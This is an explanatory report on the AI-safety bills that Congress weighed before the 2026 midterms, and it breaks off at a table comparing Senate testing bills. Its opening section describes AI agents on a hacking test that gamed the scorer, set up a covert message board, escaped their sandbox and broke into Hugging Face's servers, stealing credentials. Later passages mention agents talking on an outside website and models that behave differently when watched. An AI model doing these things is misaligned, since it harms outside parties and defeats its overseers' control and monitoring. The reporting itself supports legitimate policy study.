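# Proposals in Congress to regulate AI models before the November 2026 midterm elections

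## The incidents and warnings behind the September 2026 proposals

In September 2026, members of both parties in the United States Congress promoted bills and ideas for regulating the most capable AI models. Some would have made companies publish their safety plans or submit new models to government tests. Others would have created a legal duty of care, required a means of shutting a system down, or banned the most advanced AI. Congress left Washington to campaign for the midterm elections without passing any of them. The push came after AI systems under test at two American companies got into real computer systems without permission that summer. It also followed public statements, all within a week, by a departing researcher and then the heads of three AI companies that development was moving too fast.

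A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because a law needs a measurable definition, bills usually define the term by the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue, or both. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models and would have to meet the bills' requirements. The two most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual work.

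### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on a hacking test. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second report with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

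The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant each agent to work alone and offline. However, the agents could install software packages through an internal store called Artifactory, which was connected to the outside. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

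On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from such notes, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt it. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

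By the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task had started a new message board by leaving messages in the names of directories in Artifactory's cache, where other agents found them. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. Within hours of the board's start, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without hacking anything. They still spent several days on the intrusion because the published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether the agent obtained the flag by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could already have passed the test.

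The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for clues, and OpenAI has described the steps they took. On 9 July an agent got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting Artifactory. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day an agent uploaded a doctored dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return their own internal files, including credentials for the live system. Agents then ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* puts the number of separate hostile actions at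 roughly 17,600.

No person directed any of this. Some agents noted the problem in their written reasoning, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their looking up solutions. The difference matters little for a legislator, because on either account the agents broke into an outside company while trying to score well on a test.

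Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents were now breaking into its research systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. This connected the two incidents a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

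How a given bill would have applied depends largely on whether the model had been publicly released, and the model behind most of the activity had not. OpenAI's first statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests a product on its way to market. According to the August report, however, the main model was an internal research prototype that a small number of staff used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 was on sale to the public, but the copies in the test ran without the usual filters and with reduced safeguards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6. A legal duty would therefore have had to cover models in internal use, not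 just released ones, to reach the system behind nearly all of the attack.

Whether this was a loss of control is debatable. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI tried and failed to correct them in early July, with a new message board up within days of the repair. But once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the ExploitGym runs quickly, and by 25 July they had halted all training and use of the main model. For most of the episode, the operators could have stopped the agents but did not know they needed to. The recorded harm consisted of stolen credentials, copied code and compromised servers, which is far less than the mass deaths or very large damage that laws on catastrophic risk usually cover.

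The outside check on OpenAI's account was narrow. The three investigators spent six days on the company's premises, looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The inquiry did not cover safeguards or the extent of the security breach. METR's work is therefore good evidence of how the agents under investigation behaved, but the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

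OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and reached real systems, and both companies paused some evaluations. The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What federal law required, and what Congress had done

No federal statute set safety duties specifically for frontier developers. Insurance Journal (2025) noted in March 2025 that there was no federal AI legislation and that President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Eighteen months later, The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Congress had still not enacted a framework. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published its details, and several states had passed their own laws. General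 law still applied, including computer crime law, but the main federal hacking statute is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, so it fits awkwardly when no person picked the target.

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of closed forums on AI with company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no general law. The House set up a bipartisan task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, which published its report in December 2024. In 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a comprehensive proposal. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that leaders of both parties greeted these efforts "with a shrug". Obernolte and Lieu were both promoting bills again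 in September 2026.

### The warnings of 8 to 14 September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they put beating each other and their foreign competitors ahead of safety (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He added that some of the people building AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the following evening.

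Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about where competition leads: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If he is right, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which fits badly with sceptics' long-standing suspicion that talk of doom is a way of advertising how powerful the product is. He did still hold equity in OpenAI.

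The post carried more weight because colleagues did not dispute it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said on 9 September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

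OpenAI also appealed to Congress that day. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns." He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting for the few frontier laboratories, but not for small developers. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" at present. He also wanted companies to be required to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing, a scenario that resembles the July break-in. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus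 through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked for answers by 1 October.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* lists independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination among Amodei's proposals.

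Lehane was asking Congress for a statute about testing and reporting, while the three executives were agreeing on a more drastic and much vaguer goal, a slower pace across the industry. A bill could give Lehane everything he asked for without slowing development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to care about their image as well as the cost of the rules.

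Shares in AI companies fell on Monday 14 September. That day, Trump used his social network to dismiss the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

### Who promoted what

Press counts of the lawmakers involved vary because reporters counted different things. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three senators with AI legislation to introduce in the week of 14 September: Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, Sanders and Hawley. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, covered only bipartisan work and named eight members across the two chambers. LaCasse adds three senators who were negotiating a draft in private. Together, these accounts name thirteen different members of Congress. That is a minimum because it leaves out co-sponsors, though it includes two members, Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam,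 who were founding a caucus to work on a federal framework and had no bill yet.

Only four of these efforts began in September: the Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, Kennedy's shutdown bill, Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and the Fry–Subramanyam caucus. People with knowledge of the Senate talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the draft.

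The other proposals predated the warnings. They included a 2025 bill on evaluating AI systems by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat; the "kill switch" bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican; and the Frontier Act by Obernolte and Trahan. The sponsors now had a new argument for these bills. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about what such agents could do.

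## Published safety plans: the Frontier Act

The Frontier Act, the broadest of the bills already before Congress, relies mainly on disclosure. Under this form of regulation, a developer publishes a plan for how it looks for severe risks in its models and what it will do about them, and must by law follow that plan. Officials, auditors and the public can then compare the company's conduct with its plan. The government does not set a list of technical rules, which is appealing in a field where specific safety measures go out of date quickly. The weakness is that a company can easily comply with a plan that is vague or lenient.

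Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, co-sponsored it, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

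The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that its two sponsors released in June. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors kept the part on frontier models and spent seven weeks reworking it.

### Who the bill covers

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later modifications, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. Companies with more revenue and more spending on AI development have additional duties.

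| Level | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
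| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that roughly five companies reach the top level. His *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* is the most detailed outside reading of the bill. Franklin defended the thresholds as a way to leave startups alone. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but thinks the thresholds leave a gap. A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research venture with nothing yet to sell could spend well over $10 billion and have to file only the basic reports. King also points out that Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally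 capable models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a test of scale and a test of cause. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

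- It gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

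Under the bill, a developer's mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not include a method for weighing commercial or scientific benefits against a chance of mass deaths. Verifiers would have to propose their own methods when applying for a licence, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce.

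### What developers would publish and report

The safety plan, which the bill calls a "frontier AI framework", has to cover all of a large developer's frontier models. In it, the developer explains which abilities it would treat as a possible source of catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It also explains how outsiders check this work and how it protects its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responds to serious incidents, and makes sure its staff follow the plan. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for the plans, and the companies would have a year to publish them.

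The Frontier Act would require a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety plan. A company that failed to follow its published plan would therefore be breaking federal law and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the incident reports. A developer could still change its plan, and it would have 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons, so it could loosen a commitment before explaining why.

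Frontier developers of every size would also have to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time they release it. The report would describe the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of the risk assessments. The bill forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in the report. They could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to send Commerce the full version. Developers would not have to publish reports on models they do not release, but large developers would have to send Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

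Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to Parshall. The term covers unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

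The bill does not protect whistleblowers, although DLA Piper lists a ban on retaliation among the provisions of the June draft. An employee could use the confidential reporting channel, which is open to the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for doing so. This is a considerable weakness because the law would depend on what companies disclose, and employees are often the only people who know what a company has left out.

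### Why Commerce

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, receive the reports, keep a public register of large developers and license the verifiers. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow. The Secretary of Commerce would hold a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

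Trahan argued that the bill's choice of department would put responsibility for AI safety in public view, instead of leaving it "buried" among the national security agencies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported her remarks, which she made at an event in Washington on 15 September.

The government's conduct in June helps explain her concern. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two of its models. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). It withdrew the restrictions at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan has described existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque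 and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

The bill's procedures would do more to make oversight open than its placement in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final emergency order, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send every emergency order to congressional committees within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Much of the routine oversight would still happen out of public view. Incident reports would be confidential, and the department's yearly report to Congress on them would contain only anonymous, aggregated information.

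The new office would also start out weak. Parshall notes that the Secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation and the bill provides no budget. The bill lets Commerce charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Trahan said on 15 September that her bill should "just be the start", and Subramanyam called it "not perfect" and only a first step when he co-sponsored it.

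### Whether companies would be writing their own rules

The main objection to regulating through published plans is that companies would write their own rules and then earn credit for obeying them. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal raised a related concern in their September letter to congressional leaders, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The objection is largely correct for companies at the middle level. Their auditor would check whether they had followed the plan and examine their internal controls, but would not closely assess whether the plan was good. Commerce's minimum requirements would be the main safeguard against a weak plan, and nobody can know how strict those would be until the department writes them.

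The sponsors' answer is independent evaluation of very large developers. Each would have to give its verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were adequate. The company and Commerce would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the findings before Commerce saw them. King argues that this is better than writing technical standards into a statute, because verifiers can update their methods as models change. King also expects competition among verifiers to reward good work.

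That last argument is less convincing. The developer would choose its own verifier, and it might well avoid one known for incompetence, as King expects, but it might also avoid one known for strictness. The bill has some protection against this. Commerce would set conflict-of-interest rules and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to fall short. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. However, people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

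It is also unclear what would happen if a verifier found a plan inadequate. The largest companies would write their own plans, and a company whose plan was found inadequate would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the findings. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not filing the paperwork, but not for having an inadequate plan. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, and the Secretary could step in if the danger were imminent. Otherwise, the pressure to fix a plan would come mostly from publicity, because the company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

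This won over several critics of the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but backed the bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office collected his and other endorsements in *What They're Saying*, which leaves out opponents, though several supporters mention flaws they still want fixed. Much of the remaining opposition concerned the bill's override of state laws on the same subjects. The introduced text sets no end date for the override, while the June draft limited it to three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

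### How it would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in

If the bill had been fully in force by the spring of 2026, OpenAI would almost certainly have qualified as a very large frontier developer. Its main model in the July test was an internal prototype, so it would not have had to publish the report due at release. But the other duties would have applied if the prototype passed the computing threshold. OpenAI's plan would have had to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its summaries to Commerce and its verifier's assessments would have had to cover the catastrophic risks of internal use.

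The plan alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. The item on cybersecurity covers protecting the model's weights, not preventing the model from attacking other people's systems. Nothing on the list specifically requires a developer to describe how it isolates agents during tests, or who may decide that a suspicious test can continue. OpenAI could have made such commitments anyway, or Commerce could have required them, and letting the ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June might then have been a violation. Without such commitments, the closest thing an auditor could have checked was the plan's section on incident response.

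The duty to report incidents fits the case better. It has no general exception for agents under evaluation. The clause on deception exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But that clause also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below what the bill counts as catastrophic. The most likely ground for a report is therefore loss of control, for which the bill sets no minimum level of harm.

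The bill does not define "loss of control." Parshall, who is not a lawyer, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and planned to ask the sponsors to write that reading into the text. OpenAI could have argued for a narrower reading, since its staff eventually stopped the runs.

The reporting deadline would have depended heavily on the definition. If the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed by 26 May had started the 72-hour reporting period, the company would have had to report to Commerce by about 29 May, some six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the period had started only with the alarm on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public.

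Even an early report might have contained very little, because the bill requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves other contents to regulation. After receiving the report, the under secretary could have ordered an extra assessment by OpenAI's verifier, which would have had a legal right of access that METR's investigators lacked, but could not have subpoenaed documents. Parshall contrasts this with aviation, where a confidential reporting system exists alongside a crash investigator with subpoena power. He also warns that developers could reduce the number of reports either by training models not to attempt escapes or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching. Officials could not tell which had happened from the number of reports alone.

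In announcing the bill, Houchin cited an OpenAI model that had broken out of the company's test environment that week and argued that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the incident, though Lehane later asked Congress for such a requirement. OpenAI would have reported the incident to Commerce in confidence, and would have had to alert law enforcement only if there was an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

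## Government testing of models: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Safety Board bill

The Frontier Act would mostly leave developers and the verifiers they hire to judge the most capable models. Two Senate bills would give part of that work to the government. S. 2938, by Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. A later bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give it access to new models at least 45 days before release.

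### Who tests a model, and who can stop it

Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Developers already test their own models, as OpenAI was doing with ExploitGym. They know the models best and have full access to them, but a bad result can delay their product. An independent evaluator such as METR has less reason to hope for a good result, but it usually sees only what the company agrees to show. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR's inquiry.

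Government testers can have a legal right to see the model, and they can draw on classified information, for example about weapons, that officials could not share with most companies. Britain already has such testers in its AI Security Institute. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, the institute disclosed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, both involving real outside accounts and services.

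A testing law also has to specify what happens after a bad result. S. 2938 only requires companies to submit to tests, which gives officials information and perhaps time to warn people, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by other senators that would let the government refuse release.

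### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. The bill covers any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the Frontier Act. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

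The bill has no minimum for revenue or spending, which closes the gap for research ventures that King found in the Frontier Act. However, it also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce, and it does not define the phrase. A small company that adapts a freely downloadable frontier model could also be covered.

As soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, it would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give the Energy Department the materials needed to carry it out. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its design and training. A developer that did not comply could not sell the system, release it as open source or otherwise give outsiders access to it. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas $1 million is the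 ordinary maximum in the Frontier Act. S. 2938 does not specify who would impose the fine, and it gives companies no grace period to correct a mistake.

The department would have 90 days to start the programme. It would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its attempts to get past a model's safeguards would have to be at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. The department would give developers a formal report on the risks, use the results to recommend ways of containing dangerous systems and, where feasible, arrange for outside assessors to test models independently.

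An adverse incident can be a loss of control, a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon, or a threat to critical infrastructure. The term also covers "scheming", in which the system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It is hard to see how a laboratory test could measure that erosion, since a model's effect on jobs, for example, depends on what thousands of employers do with it.

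The Frontier Act leaves "loss of control" undefined, and S. 2938 goes to the other extreme. Under its definition, a system is out of control if it does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- breaks rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- acts outside its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
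- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last item in the definition mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100. Such breadth would be a serious defect in a law that fined companies for losing control of a model. It matters less in S. 2938, where the definition only determines what the department studies, but officials would still have to separate trivial failures from serious ones to produce meaningful figures.

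The bill sets no passing score or waiting period, so a developer could hand over everything the department requested, do badly on every test and release the model the next day. The one uncertainty is the word "participate", which the bill also leaves undefined. The department might argue that a company has not participated until the tests are complete, in which case a slow test could delay a release.

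The secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

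S. 2938 is therefore mainly a way of collecting evidence for a later law. Hawley's office presented it as a transparency measure in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). *Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, instead called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That is a reasonable reading because the department would have to draft proposals for licensing, but Congress would still have to vote on them. The prospect of later regulation also appealed to some supporters. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as a step towards "rules of the road" in ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

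### The request for a vote and the inquiry into OpenAI

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not reached the floor a year later. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in their mid-September letter and warned that Congress could not put off legislating on frontier AI much longer, Solender reported. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". This understates the bill, because informal testing depends on what a company will agree to, while S. 2938 would let officials demand a model's weights.

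Both senators were also questioning OpenAI. Blumenthal's letter of 9 September raised an episode not covered by METR's week of data. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, and wrote that the affair showed the need for mandatory independent auditing of the kind his bill would require. This slightly overstates the bill, which provides for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible" and has no procedure for investigating past incidents.

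Hawley opened a formal inquiry through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates his letter to 9 September as well. Mills reported that Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessness for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. Hawley also complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, and he requested documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies in general. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

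On 30 September Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938.

Other members had also struggled to get information through voluntary requests. Casar told OpenAI that its reply to his questions was "insufficient", partly because the company had not released the logs he wanted. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access needed to assess OpenAI's models. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have demanded much of this material for its tests, and OpenAI would have faced a daily fine for refusing.

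### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner had already introduced a bill on government access in July. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), or S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The bill defines frontier models by ability instead of computing power. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests that decide which models qualify. Defining models by ability avoids a threshold that goes out of date, but developers would have little certainty about which models are covered until the board had developed its tests.

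Companies would not have to follow the NSA's advice after testing. Those that failed to provide access would face the penalty of at least $100,000 a day, but would have seven days to correct the failure before the attorney general took action. During the July bill's waiting period, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that make software for them, could use a secure facility to find out how a new model might affect their systems and repair weaknesses before its public release. This use of the waiting period would not require a power to block the model. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts the bill's compulsory access with the voluntary White House framework.

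Warner's September bill is more ambitious. It is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Senator Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) co-sponsored it, and Senator Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) spoke for it on the Senate floor. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out the main terms. The AI Safety Board would write enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

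| | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | S. 5061 (Warner, July) | AI Safety Board bill (Warner, September) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the model | Energy Department | National Security Agency | Board in the Commerce Department |
| When | On request, from the start of training | At least 21 days before release | At least 45 days before release |
| What officials can do afterwards | Report to the developer and advise Congress | Give voluntary guidance | Apply binding standards and security controls |

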